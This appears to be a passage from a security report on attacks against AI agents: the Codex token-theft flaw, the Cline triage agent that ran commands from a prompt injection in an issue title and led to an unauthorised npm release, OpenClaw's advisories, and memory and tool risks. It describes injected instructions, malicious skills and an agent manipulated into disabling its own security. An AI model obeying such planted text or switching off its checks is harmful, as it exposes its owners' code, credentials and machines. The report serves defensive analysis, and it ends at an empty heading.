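BeyondTrust's chief security architect, Kinnaird McQuade, said the token gave read and write access to the victim's entire codebase. According to hasamba's forum summary of BeyondTrust's report, in *AI Security*, the default permissions covered repositories, branches and automated workflows, as well as an organisation's private resources if the organisation had authorised Codex.

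The token expired quickly, but SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* describes how the researchers automated the theft so that an attacker could use a token while it was still valid. A short lifetime offers limited protection because a program can copy a private repository in minutes, and changes to the code remain after the token expires.

The container protected the user's own computer because the injected commands ran on OpenAI's servers. But it also held the token and, by default, had internet access during setup, so an attacker could get the user's code without escaping the container.

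From there the harm could spread to colleagues who used Codex on the same repository, then to other repositories they could change, and eventually to people who ran the resulting software. BeyondTrust demonstrated stealing tokens, including from several users of one repository. The later steps are inferred from what the tokens permitted, and the published accounts don't describe anyone carrying them out against a real product.

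### How OpenAI repaired Codex

BeyondTrust reported the flaw on December 16, 2025. According to hasamba, OpenAI released a first fix on December 23, a fix for the branch name on January 22, and further protection on January 30 that also reduced the token's access to GitHub. On February 5, OpenAI rated the flaw critical and allowed BeyondTrust to publish, which it did on March 30. Some reports date the repair to February 5, but SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft* also says it was complete in January.

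The changes included stricter input checks and better escaping of shell commands. OpenAI also shortened the tokens' lifetime, according to SiliconANGLE. The escaping fixes the flaw, and the shorter lifetime reduces what an attacker could gain from a future one.

The flaw affected the ChatGPT website and Codex's command-line program, software development kit and code editor extension. The faulty step was in OpenAI's cloud, and these products were probably affected because they could send tasks to it. OpenAI could therefore fix the central problem without waiting for every user to upgrade.

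Nobody has reported any misuse. CSO Online's *OpenAI patches twin leaks as Codex slips and ChatGPT spills* (2026) attributes this to BeyondTrust's post and adds that OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions. Only OpenAI and GitHub could check whether other people's tasks had used hostile branch names, because BeyondTrust could see only its own tests. The lack of reports is reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published what it searched for.

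### An agent that answered strangers' bug reports

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run from the command line or as an extension to their code editor. The weakness in this incident was in a different agent, which the maintainers used to help run the project on GitHub, so nobody had to trick Cline itself.

People report bugs to an open-source project by opening an issue, a public post with a title and a description. On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers set up Anthropic's Claude Code to read each new issue and write a first response. It ran in GitHub Actions, a service that carries out automated jobs for a repository. The maintainers gave Claude Code a shell tool and let anyone with a GitHub account trigger it by opening an issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) called this arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

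Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains that the title of each issue went straight into the model's prompt. He tested the flaw on his own copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran the injected command in every attempt. He doesn't say how many attempts he made, so the result doesn't establish a 100% success rate. Still, it shows that Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, didn't reliably block the injection.

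The agent had fairly narrow permissions on GitHub. It could read the code and write on issues, but it couldn't change the code. The only important secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's service. Someone who checked only this access might have thought the worst possible outcome was a large bill.

However, the agent's job shared a cache, which keeps files from one job for later jobs to reuse, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the triage agent could tamper with files that the publishing job would rely on, and that job held the credentials for releasing Cline.

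The credentials for Cline's nightly test versions could also publish its ordinary releases. Marketplaces for editor extensions tie a credential to the publisher, and npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, ties it to the package. Cline used the same publisher and npm package for both kinds of release.

### Cline's missed warnings

Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, through GitHub and by email. He tried again on January 8, January 18 and February 7, once by writing to Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number that appeared to be automatically generated. He published his findings on February 9, and the maintainers removed the triage agent within 30 minutes.

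They also began replacing the exposed credentials, but they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm page they used to check their work showed no active tokens, so they believed they had finished.

The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold working credentials for npm and for Open VSX, one of the extension marketplaces. Khan passed the claim on to Cline. On February 11, Cline replied that it had replaced every publishing credential and that the old ones no longer worked. This was wrong about the npm token, and it was the second specific warning Cline had missed.

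### The unauthorised release

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, it differed from the previous release only by an added installation script, which installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The maintainers published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, so the unauthorised release was the latest version for about eight hours.

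The release had roughly 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads of the package in the month up to the incident. That is about 4,600 in an average eight hours, so the release seems to have spread through ordinary installations and updates, without the attacker promoting it. Probably fewer than 4,000 developers were affected, since build systems download packages too. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (The Hacker News, 2026).

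A monitoring system run by Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release after 14 minutes. Earlier releases had come from an automated process that attached a signed record of where the package was built. This one came directly from a user account and had no such record. Cline had already adopted the safer publishing method, but Plate points out that the maintainers had apparently left the older one enabled, which accepted a long-lived token from anyone who had it.

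### How serious the release was

Cline's advisory rates the incident low in severity. Likhith considers it much more serious, warning that OpenClaw gives an attacker a lasting foothold because it runs in the background with wide access to the machine. But Plate, who works for the security company Endor Labs, says this release installed OpenClaw without installing or starting its background service. He thinks the incident has "more the character of a prank than a serious attack" and sees no need for affected users to replace their passwords.

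Plate seems right about what happened to users. An attacker can't send commands to software that isn't running, and the advisory only instructs users to upgrade Cline and to remove OpenClaw if they don't want it.

The "low" rating understates the access the attacker had. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a version that stole passwords, and the installation script would have run it on the machines of thousands of developers. The damage was mild because the attacker chose a mild payload. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, objects to the low rating and says the breach was as severe as a breach can be, which is fair for the access but not for the damage.

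### What is known about the route from issue to package

Reports often say that in the Cline incident an issue title tricked the agent, and the attacker then took the token through the cache and published the package. The evidence is good for the first and last steps but weaker for the middle one, although The Hacker News says the whole sequence is "exactly what happened".

Khan reproduced the flaw in the triage agent, and Cline confirmed it. Cline also confirmed that the exposed npm token was still active and that somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0.

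There is strong evidence that someone attacked the agent on Cline's own repository. Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue whose title contained a prompt injection. The issue was from January 28, 12 days before the public disclosure, and the injection's wording closely followed tests that Khan had run on his public copy of the repository. In an update quoted by the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan says he did not conduct overt testing on Cline's repository. He also told Bargury that the attacker's account wasn't his.

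The archived issue shows an attempt, but not what the agent did next. Khan found failures in Cline's publishing jobs between January 31 and February 3 that looked like signs of a tampered cache. He considered the triage agent the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. Cline's post-mortem describes how an attacker could have moved from the agent to the credentials, but doesn't report any record of someone doing so.

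Two claims are therefore inferences: that the token was stolen by this route, and that the person who opened the issue also published the package. Bargury has high confidence in both. The timing and the anonymous email about working credentials support them. It would be hard to explain otherwise how a stranger got the token, but the public record doesn't rule out a different leak. The AI Incident Database sensibly writes that the actor "reportedly" used this path.

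The motive is also uncertain. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the payload was harmless and the same account had just tested a repository where the software company New Relic invited such attempts. There, the account tried command injection through a branch name, the same type of flaw as in Codex. Even if he is right, installing software on strangers' machines without permission is still an attack.

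### How Cline's maintainers responded

After the release, the maintainers revoked the right token and compared every version published since December 21 with the source code. Cline says this audit covered npm and three extension marketplaces and found no other unauthorised release. It also says nobody changed its source code or took user data.

The maintainers have not brought back the triage agent and say any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Jobs that hold publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache. Publishing to npm now works only through the automated process, which uses no long-lived tokens that an attacker could steal. When the maintainers replace a credential, they now test whether the old one still works instead of relying on a management page.

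Cline is also setting up a formal process for handling security reports, which may matter as much as the technical changes. If someone had read Khan's first message in early January and removed the agent, the January 28 attempt would have had no target.

### Why Codex and Cline needed different repairs

Proper escaping was enough to fix the flaw in Codex. At Cline, the model followed an instruction in a stranger's issue title and wrote the command itself, and the shell tool ran it as designed. This is prompt injection leading to command execution, so escaping the title for a shell would not have helped.

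Bargury's reconstruction of Cline's setup makes this a little less clear because it shows the title inside a shell command, which would have been command injection as well. But the original settings, which Khan reproduces, pass the title to Claude Code as part of its prompt, so his version is more reliable.

The two cases also differ in who could attack. An attacker needed some control over a repository that the victim used to exploit Codex, but needed only a free GitHub account to exploit Cline, where the possible victims included everyone who installed the product. Khan was most worried about Cline's editor extensions, because Cline had recently celebrated five million installations and many editors update extensions automatically. The maintainers had replaced the credentials for publishing the extensions on February 9, so the release eight days later reached only the command-line program.

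Other companies besides Cline had connected vulnerable agents to their repositories. In August, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reported that researchers had run code and stolen credentials through coding agents in the three companies' own GitHub repositories. The companies had shipped similar default settings to their customers, so customers who kept those settings could have the same weakness.

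## OpenClaw: a personal assistant with a shell, messages and accounts

OpenClaw, the program that the unauthorised Cline release installed, is an open-source personal assistant. Users send it requests from messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and it carries them out on their own computers, where it can run shell commands, edit files, browse the web and use their accounts. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. He renamed it twice after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and it became OpenClaw on January 29, 2026, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026). By August 26 it had about 388,000 stars on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

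Earlier agent frameworks required some programming, but people without technical training could install OpenClaw. Its popularity attracted security researchers, who reported hundreds of flaws in its first months. Their reports are one of the best available records of where flaws occur in agent software, although the totals are easy to misread.

### How OpenClaw works

Suppose a user sends a Telegram message asking OpenClaw to tidy the downloads folder. Going by the description that Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) give in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, the request passes through the software like this:

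1. A channel adapter, the code that connects OpenClaw to one messaging service, receives the message and checks whether the sender is on the owner's allowlist. The researchers, from Texas A&M University, counted 15 supported services.
2. The adapter passes the message to the gateway, a server program that connects the other parts. The gateway checks who is connecting to it and keeps track of commands that are waiting for the owner's approval.
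3. The agent runtime sends the message to a language model and runs the usual cycle of tool calls. The owner chooses the model, which can be a commercial one or one that runs locally.
4. If the model asks for a shell command, the gateway forwards the tool call to a separate process on the owner's machine. This process compares the command with an allowlist, checks whether it has approval and runs it.

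OpenClaw can run this last step inside a sandbox using Docker, a program for running containers. Without the sandbox, the command runs directly on the owner's machine.

Owners can also install skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that let the agent do new tasks. Many come from ClawHub, a public marketplace. OpenClaw adds a skill's instructions to the model's prompt and trusts them as if the owner had written them.

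Only the third step involves a language model. The rest is ordinary code, and the four flaws below were all in that code.

### A project path in an error message

OpenClaw's Mac app can work with an agent on another computer over SSH, the remote login protocol. To do this, the app built a shell script that changed to the user's project folder on that computer and printed an error message if the change failed. The app did not properly escape the folder's path in the error message, so a path containing shell punctuation could run a command on the other computer.

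The shell parses a line that prints an error message in the same way as any other line, but a programmer may not think of it as dangerous because it only prints text.

GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has OS Command Injection via Project Root Path in sshNodeCommand* (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-25157, and a related one, in which the app accepted an SSH address that began with a hyphen and the login program treated that address as an option. An attacker could use this second flaw, a form of argument injection, to run commands on the user's own Mac.

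To exploit either flaw, an attacker had to influence the user's connection settings, for example by persuading the user to adopt a malicious configuration. Only the Mac app's remote mode was vulnerable, so people who used OpenClaw from the command line, through the web gateway or on a phone were not affected. The severity score is 7.7 in GitHub's database and 7.8 in the CVE Program's record (2026). Version 2026.1.29 fixes both flaws.

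### A variable inside the sandbox

The second flaw, CVE-2026-24763, affected only people who had turned on the Docker sandbox. When OpenClaw built the shell command for running something in the container, it unsafely handled `PATH`, an environment variable that lists the folders where a shell looks for programs. A logged-in user who could supply environment variables could therefore run unintended commands in the container, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot Docker Execution has Authenticated Command Injection via PATH Environment Variable* (2026). Version 2026.1.29 fixes this flaw too.

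The attacker could read the container's files and environment variables, which may include private data. A well-configured container should have kept the attacker out of the rest of the machine, but according to the advisory, the danger is greater if the owner has given the container extra privileges.

The CVE Program's *Authenticated Command Injection in OpenClaw Docker Execution via PATH Environment Variable* (2026) gives the sandbox flaw a score of 8.8, higher than the Mac app's flaw, even though the Mac flaw could reach the user's own computer. The sandbox flaw scores higher mainly because an attacker could exploit it over a network, easily and without the owner's help. The Mac flaw required the user to do something and depended on circumstances outside the attacker's control.

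### Settings that any local program could change

CVE-2026-25593 was a flaw in the gateway. A program on the same machine could connect without logging in and change the gateway's configuration. The gateway checked the format of the new settings, but not whether their contents were safe. One setting gave the location of a command-line program, and OpenClaw later used a shell to find that program. Text in the setting could then run as a command with the gateway's privileges.

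Version 2026.1.20 fixes the flaw. For owners who couldn't upgrade, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw vulnerable to Unauthenticated Local RCE via WebSocket config.apply* (2026) recommends turning on the gateway's login and not using custom values for the setting. The CVE Program's *OpenClaw Affected by Unauthenticated Local RCE via WebSocket config.apply* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.4. On February 9, three days after publication, CISA noted in that record that it knew of no exploitation.

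Like AutoGen Studio, the gateway trusted requests because they came from the same machine. The advisory describes an attacker who already has a program running there. This limits the danger somewhat, because a program running under the owner's account could usually do similar harm without OpenClaw. The flaw mattered more if the program had fewer privileges than the gateway, for example because it ran under another account.

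### The name of an attachment

A stranger could exploit the fourth flaw, CVE-2026-32917, by sending a message with an attachment. OpenClaw can fetch iMessage attachments from another computer, such as a separate Mac that receives the owner's messages. To copy an attachment, it passed the file's path to `scp`, a standard program for copying files between computers. The sender controlled the file name, and a name containing shell punctuation could run a command on the computer that held the attachment.

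OpenClaw started `scp` directly, without a local shell, which is the standard fix for command injection. But the path still reached a shell on the other computer. Passing arguments as a list protects only the first program that receives them, so a programmer also has to know what that program does with them.

Version 2026.3.13 rejects any path that contains shell punctuation. At worst, this blocks a harmless attachment with an odd name. The flaw affected only owners who had set up OpenClaw to fetch attachments from another computer.

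GitHub Advisory Database's *OpneClaw accepts unsanitized iMessage attachment paths which allowed SCP remote-path command injection* (2026) scores the flaw 7.2 (high), while VulnCheck's *Remote Command Injection via Unsanitized iMessage Attachment Paths in SCP* scores it 9.2 (critical). Both give the same ratings for how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much harm it can do. GitHub's score is lower because it also takes into account, as CVSS 4.0 allows, that nobody had reported an attack or published attack code as of March. The 9.2 is therefore the better guide to the flaw itself.

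None of the four advisories lists a misled model as a condition. With the attachment, the agent's owner didn't have to do anything either.

OpenClaw has had other command injection flaws. GitHub Advisory Database's *Prevent shell injection in macOS keychain credential write* (2026) describes one in the code that saved renewed login details on a Mac. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has command injection via Windows shell fallback in Lobster tool execution* (2026) describes another in an extension called Lobster, which retried with a Windows shell if a program failed to start. The programmers may have added the retry for reliability, but it brought back the risk of command injection that starting programs directly avoids.

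### Where researchers found the flaws

Between January 31 and April 15, 2026, OpenClaw accumulated 470 security advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted them by the part of the software that each one concerned:

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy (the allowlist and approvals) | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
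| Sandbox containers | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious advisories, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. It connects the other parts, so an attacker who controls it can reach them. One of its better-known flaws, CVE-2026-25253, let a web page hijack a connection to the gateway and had a severity score of 8.8, according to Li and colleagues.

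The flaws in the message channels often came from how adapters checked whether a sender was someone the owner trusted. Messaging services give each account a permanent identifier, but many adapters also accepted the name shown on screen. In Nextcloud Talk, any user can change their display name, so if the owner had allowed `alice`, another user could take that name and instruct the agent. Telegram had a similar problem because someone can claim a username that another person has given up.

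The developers had done this on purpose to make the allowlist easier to fill in. One of OpenClaw's automated tests checked that a Telegram username was enough to get in. When the developers fixed the flaw, they reversed that test to check that a username is rejected. They also wrote a tool that replaces usernames in existing allowlists with permanent numbers, so that the fix wouldn't lock out people whom owners had already approved.

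Suwansathit and colleagues blame the flaws on the adapters' developers working separately, each deciding which name to trust. They argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all these flaws, which is convincing because the same error appeared on so many services.

The 77 advisories about the command policy also share a cause. The policy parsed a command's text to determine which program would run, then checked whether that program was on the allowlist. If the shell parsed the same text differently, OpenClaw could approve one command and run another.

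The sandbox flaws were often configuration problems. OpenClaw left isolation to Docker, so protection depended on how the owner or the agent had set up each container.

### Ordinary faults and misled models

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the model's context, which is everything the model reads during a session. In one case, OpenClaw copied details about a Slack channel into the system prompt, where a model would tend to treat them as instructions. The other 459 advisories mostly describe faults that could occur in any networked program, such as missing login checks and careless handling of file paths.

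This supports Microsoft's argument about Semantic Kernel that developers should look first at the code around the model. The name check in Nextcloud Talk would still have been flawed even if the model never followed a stranger's instructions. Programmers also know how to repair such faults, often by deleting code. The fix for Nextcloud Talk only removed the comparison with the display name.

The 2.3% figure doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from misled models. Attackers can mislead a model many times without producing an advisory, because no update to OpenClaw would fix the weakness.

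The table also shows where each fault was, which can differ from where an attack begins. An attacker might have to mislead the model to reach a fault in the command policy, but the researchers would still count the fault under the command policy. They consider manipulation of the model's context the defining feature of attacks on agents. A command policy can't detect this manipulation, because a misled model's tool call looks the same as one the owner wanted.

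Skills and plugins together account for 28 advisories, yet investigators eventually identified 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, according to Li and colleagues. In an early check, the company Koi Security found that 341 of 2,857 skills, or about 12%, were malicious. One skill that Suwansathit and colleagues examined posed as a tool for financial data. Its instructions led the agent to tell its owner to install another program first, which was malware. The owner installed the program personally, so OpenClaw's command policy had no command to block.

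### Why advisory counts do not measure risk

Counts of OpenClaw's flaws vary by source. Li and colleagues note that public trackers listed just over 100 advisories by April. The Texas A&M researchers counted 470. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger reports 1,309 submissions between January 10 and April 30, of which the maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The Texas A&M count therefore probably covers the advisories published by mid-April.

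The count also depends on how hard people look for flaws. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit that ended on February 16, and another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February. OpenClaw's code is very unlikely to have become twice as bad in that time. In Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, the security company AISLE advertised that it had become the largest source of these disclosures. Steinberger complains that researchers treat every CVE against the project as "a career trophy".

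A total also gives every advisory the same weight. A flaw in the Slack adapter doesn't affect an owner who uses only Telegram, but a gateway flaw can affect nearly everyone. The 77 advisories about the command policy may all stem from one bad assumption, so replacing the policy could do more good than fixing each flaw separately.

Publishing advisories makes a project look worse, too. OpenCode's developers fixed a serious flaw without publishing an advisory, so the flaw isn't counted in OpenCode's total. OpenClaw's long list shows that the software had many flaws, but also that its maintainers disclosed them. Estimating the risk would require knowing how many vulnerable copies strangers can reach, what those copies have access to and how often attackers succeed, none of which can be worked out from the advisories.

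### What users and developers reported

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* a study from York University in Toronto published in October, is based on complaints and discussions instead of advisories. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's repository. They kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete concern. They gave each of these 342 reports at least one label from MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, for a total of 521 labels.

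Access problems, such as weak logins and excessive permissions, made up 35.3% of the labels, followed by exposure of private data (18.4%), injection (16.7%) and unsafe execution (11.7%), which includes malicious skills and plugins. Some of the reported problems can happen without an attacker. One user complained that OpenClaw had started sending messages from their Discord and Instagram accounts without permission. Another found that the agent had spent six hours in a loop, using about two million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

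The 16.7% covers the whole injection group, not just command injection. The most common label in the group was improper input validation, a broad category, and the group also includes prompt injection, which Reddit users mentioned more often than developers did. The figure is also a share of labels, not reports, and one report could have several labels. Reddit posts averaged about two labels each and GitHub issues about one, so 63% of the labels came from Reddit, even though its posts usually had less technical detail.

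Akhond and colleagues acknowledge that the reports aren't confirmed flaws. Some describe fears, such as the post that gave the study its title, which says a malicious email "could" make the agent leak data or run commands but doesn't say that one did. The sample leans towards people who post in public, and companies that use OpenClaw privately may have different problems.

The researchers used two language models to pick out relevant posts, then read all 1,218 that both models had selected. They also checked a few hundred of the roughly 24,000 rejected posts and found no relevant ones. Because this sample was small, they treat their totals as minimums. The manual work seems careful, since two people assessed each item separately and agreed completely on 96.6%.

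Both studies found more problems with access than with injection. The general finding is more believable because they used different material, but their percentages can't be compared, since one study counted advisories by their place in the software and the other counted labels by type of weakness. The York researchers also collected 543 safeguards that Reddit users suggested to each other, and concluded that OpenClaw leaves too much of its security to its users.

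### The maintainers' answer

Steinberger accepts that OpenClaw had real flaws, including faulty logins and ways around the sandbox. His main complaint is about the quality of the reports. Of 109 that researchers marked as critical, the maintainers closed 95 as invalid. Many were in effect complaints that the agent runs commands, which is what its users want. The maintainers judged these reports themselves, so the 87% rejection rate isn't neutral evidence. They did publish the other 14, however, and they accepted the attachment flaw because it let outside content run commands on a host.

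The maintainers responded by writing down whom OpenClaw trusts and what it is supposed to allow, so that they could tell a flaw from normal behaviour. They also moved functions out of the core into optional plugins, tightened the allowlists and added automated tests. OpenClaw now has an optional mode for approving commands. Fixed rules apply first, a reviewer looks at low-risk commands that the rules don't cover, and people still make some decisions. ClawHub now scans skills for malware, but the scanner makes many mistakes. Of the more than 700 moderation cases the team closed in one month, about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

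Steinberger also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says the researchers gave the agents broad shell access, disabled the safeguards and used no sandbox, then presented the results as typical for ordinary users. His objection to the disabled safeguards is fair, but the one about the sandbox is weaker, because his own post tells groups and companies to "turn on sandboxing", which suggests that it was off by default.

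### The Trail of Bits audit

In September, OpenClaw announced the results of an audit by Trail of Bits, a security consulting firm. The audit was part of a programme in which AI models search important open-source software for flaws and security engineers review the findings. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says the human review is meant to spare maintainers from sorting through bad reports, which Steinberger had complained about. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers and models found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the programme's first week.

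ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own report, reports 24 confirmed flaws. Two were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, and none was critical. The fixes are in version 2026.8.1 and in the long-term support release, 2026.7.33.

The recurring faults were in how OpenClaw checked permissions. Sometimes a limit on a request didn't apply to all of the steps that followed from it. The same thing could have several internal names, which could cause a check to go wrong. Sometimes OpenClaw checked one resource or action and then used another. An agent working on a long task could also keep its access after the owner had withdrawn it. To fix this last fault, OpenClaw has to check permissions again while the agent works, which a program that finishes in a second rarely needs to do.

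The result is encouraging compared with the spring, when the gateway alone had seven critical advisories, and suggests that the easiest and worst flaws are gone. However, reviewers can miss flaws, and attackers have more time to look for them. OpenAI, which ran the programme, also employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw. Those ties give no reason to doubt the 24 flaws, but they make further audits by people with no connection to the project desirable.

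### Version 2.0 and the sandbox

The release with the audit fixes, 2026.8.1, is also called OpenClaw 2.0, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw rolls out system-wide overhaul, updates security controls across agent platform* (2026). It came out at the end of August with simpler installation, a new browser app and a new sandbox for untrusted code, which is off by default. OpenClaw now keeps passwords and keys in a separate store on the owner's machine, but doesn't encrypt them. These details come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a critical article in The Register, a technology news site.

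There are good reasons to leave a sandbox off in a personal assistant. People install OpenClaw so that it can use their files, programs and accounts, and a sandbox blocks much of this until they configure it. OpenClaw's design assumes "one trusted person per agent", and someone who instructs an agent on their own computer could run the same commands themselves. Steinberger says most security work so far has protected groups of users from each other, sometimes to the detriment of features for people who use OpenClaw alone.

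This argument covers the person who gives the agent orders, but not the text that the agent reads. Even a trustworthy owner's agent receives emails and attachments from strangers, opens their web pages and may load their skills, and any of these can be unsafe. OpenClaw became popular partly because it required so little technical knowledge, so the people who most need a sandbox are also the least likely to turn one on. Li and colleagues argue that the choices that made it easy to use, including its wide access to the owner's system, also caused its most serious vulnerabilities.

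Version 2.0 also adds shared cloud sessions, as Pogorelec reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). Several people can now work with one agent, which makes the assumption harder to keep to. Steinberger had already warned that anyone who shares an agent also shares its access to tools, and advised companies to use separate agents and credentials for people who don't trust each other. Teams that use shared sessions need to set up this separation themselves, because the default settings don't do it.

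On balance, the critics are right about the default, at least for agents that read material from strangers. But turning on a sandbox would not have prevented any of the four command injection flaws. Three of them allowed commands to run outside the sandbox, through the Mac app, the gateway and the computer that held the attachments, and the fourth was in the sandbox's own code. A sandbox limits what the model's tool calls can do, but more than half of the 470 advisories concerned the gateway and the message channels, which handle a request before the model makes any tool call.

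## Why access to tools widens the harm

An injected command runs with the AI agent's privileges, which tend to be broad because people install agents to work in their files and accounts. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C equates the impact of prompt injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Command injection can be worse because the attacker may also get the passwords and keys those tools use.

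People who consider agents more dangerous than other software usually make five claims. An agent reads text from more strangers, holds credentials for many services, acts in its user's name, works without a person watching each step, and keeps memory and scheduled tasks that can outlast an attack. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

### Text from more strangers

A website's programmers choose the form fields that strangers' text arrives in, and they can check each one. An agent's owner often doesn't know what the agent will read next, even though a personal assistant receives text from far fewer strangers than a popular website does. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, list files, search results and even photos from a connected phone as places where an attacker could hide instructions to OpenClaw.

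*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA (2026) and four other agencies, states that every tool, data source and memory store connected to an agent gives attackers another way in.

This claim is about how likely an attack is, not how much damage it does. It applies to Cline's triage agent and OpenClaw's attachment flaw, but not to Langflow, which attackers could exploit without an agent reading anything.

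### Credentials for many services

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) notes that OpenClaw agents often have to load credentials for email, cloud services and local tools. If the credentials are long-lived or stored as plain text, an attacker who steals them can use them from another machine long after losing access to the agent. A token for OpenClaw's gateway is especially valuable because the gateway both checks who is connecting and controls what runs.

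Akhond and colleagues also found that OpenClaw tends to gather keys for AI models, messaging services and plugins in one place. One Reddit user complained that OpenClaw kept logins and bank tokens in plain text files. That claim is unconfirmed, but the intruders on Sysdig's decoy Langflow servers searched for this kind of material.

An attacker may still be able to reach more than a list of the agent's own credentials suggests. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research ran penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to find flaws) on two commercial agent products, one of which was an assistant that diagnosed bugs in GitHub repositories. They took control of the container where the assistant ran and found that it could also reach cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the assistant. A bug report in one project could therefore have exposed the code of another. Cline's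 triage agent had a similar weakness in its shared cache.

### Actions in the user's name

A service that receives a valid token normally carries out the request, whoever sent it. The token exposed by Codex, for example, let its holder act on GitHub as the user.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent access to its finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and can then change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this activity looks like a trusted agent doing its job, so the company is slow to notice the attack.

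Something close to the last part happened in one of IBM's tests, run by Eykholt and colleagues. The developers relied on a system built for ordinary applications to monitor the bug assistant's hosts. It didn't flag the agent's actions because they came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

Valid credentials don't always hide an intruder. StepSecurity spotted the unauthorised Cline release even though the attacker had used a valid token. An owner can also give an agent its own identity. In the *Agents of Chaos* (2026) experiment, the OpenClaw agents had separate email accounts, so someone who hijacked an agent could send messages as that agent but not from the owner's address.

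### No person watching each step

Agents save time because nobody has to supervise them. Cline's triage agent, for instance, ran commands without anyone's approval.

Requiring a person to start the agent may not help much. The developers of IBM's bug assistant argued that a user who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The testers showed how weak this consent was by hiding instructions in an issue so that a person viewing it on GitHub saw nothing odd, while the agent read the full text.

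Ordinary web servers also handle millions of requests without supervision, but a programmer decided in advance what each kind of request could do, and colleagues could review that decision. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, so it may take an action that no one considered beforehand.

Close supervision matters less for command injection than for prompt injection. With mcp-remote, for example, there was no tool call to approve. Supervision would mostly help limit the harm an attacker does afterwards through the agent's normal tools.

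### Memory and scheduled tasks

Many agents keep information between conversations, so hostile text from one can carry over to the next, which can't happen with a chatbot that has no memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an office assistant that stays dormant until an event such as an incoming email triggers it, then stores a summary, some facts or the full text in long-term memory. In the paper's example, the assistant stores a changed deadline and uses it when drafting a later email. It could store a false deadline or a hostile instruction in the same way.

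Some agents can also change their own instructions. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit any file in their workspace, including the files containing those instructions, and OpenClaw could start them on a schedule. Eykholt and colleagues point out that OpenClaw usually runs with its owner's privileges and can reach its own code. In principle, an attacker who manipulated it once could make it turn off its own security features. If the owner can use administrator rights without a password, the attacker could also change passwords and keep control of the machine.

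This is the least well-documented of the five claims so far. The public accounts of the Langflow and Cline attacks don't report anyone planting instructions in an agent's memory. The lasting access at Cline came from a stolen token, and any project could have a token stolen.

Intruders have long been able to keep their access to ordinary machines after a restart, usually by installing a program. An agent's memory gives them another place to hide instructions, one that security software doesn't normally search because a planted instruction looks like ordinary text. Upgrading the agent would fix the original flaw but would not remove the instruction.

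### What an attacker can do by running code

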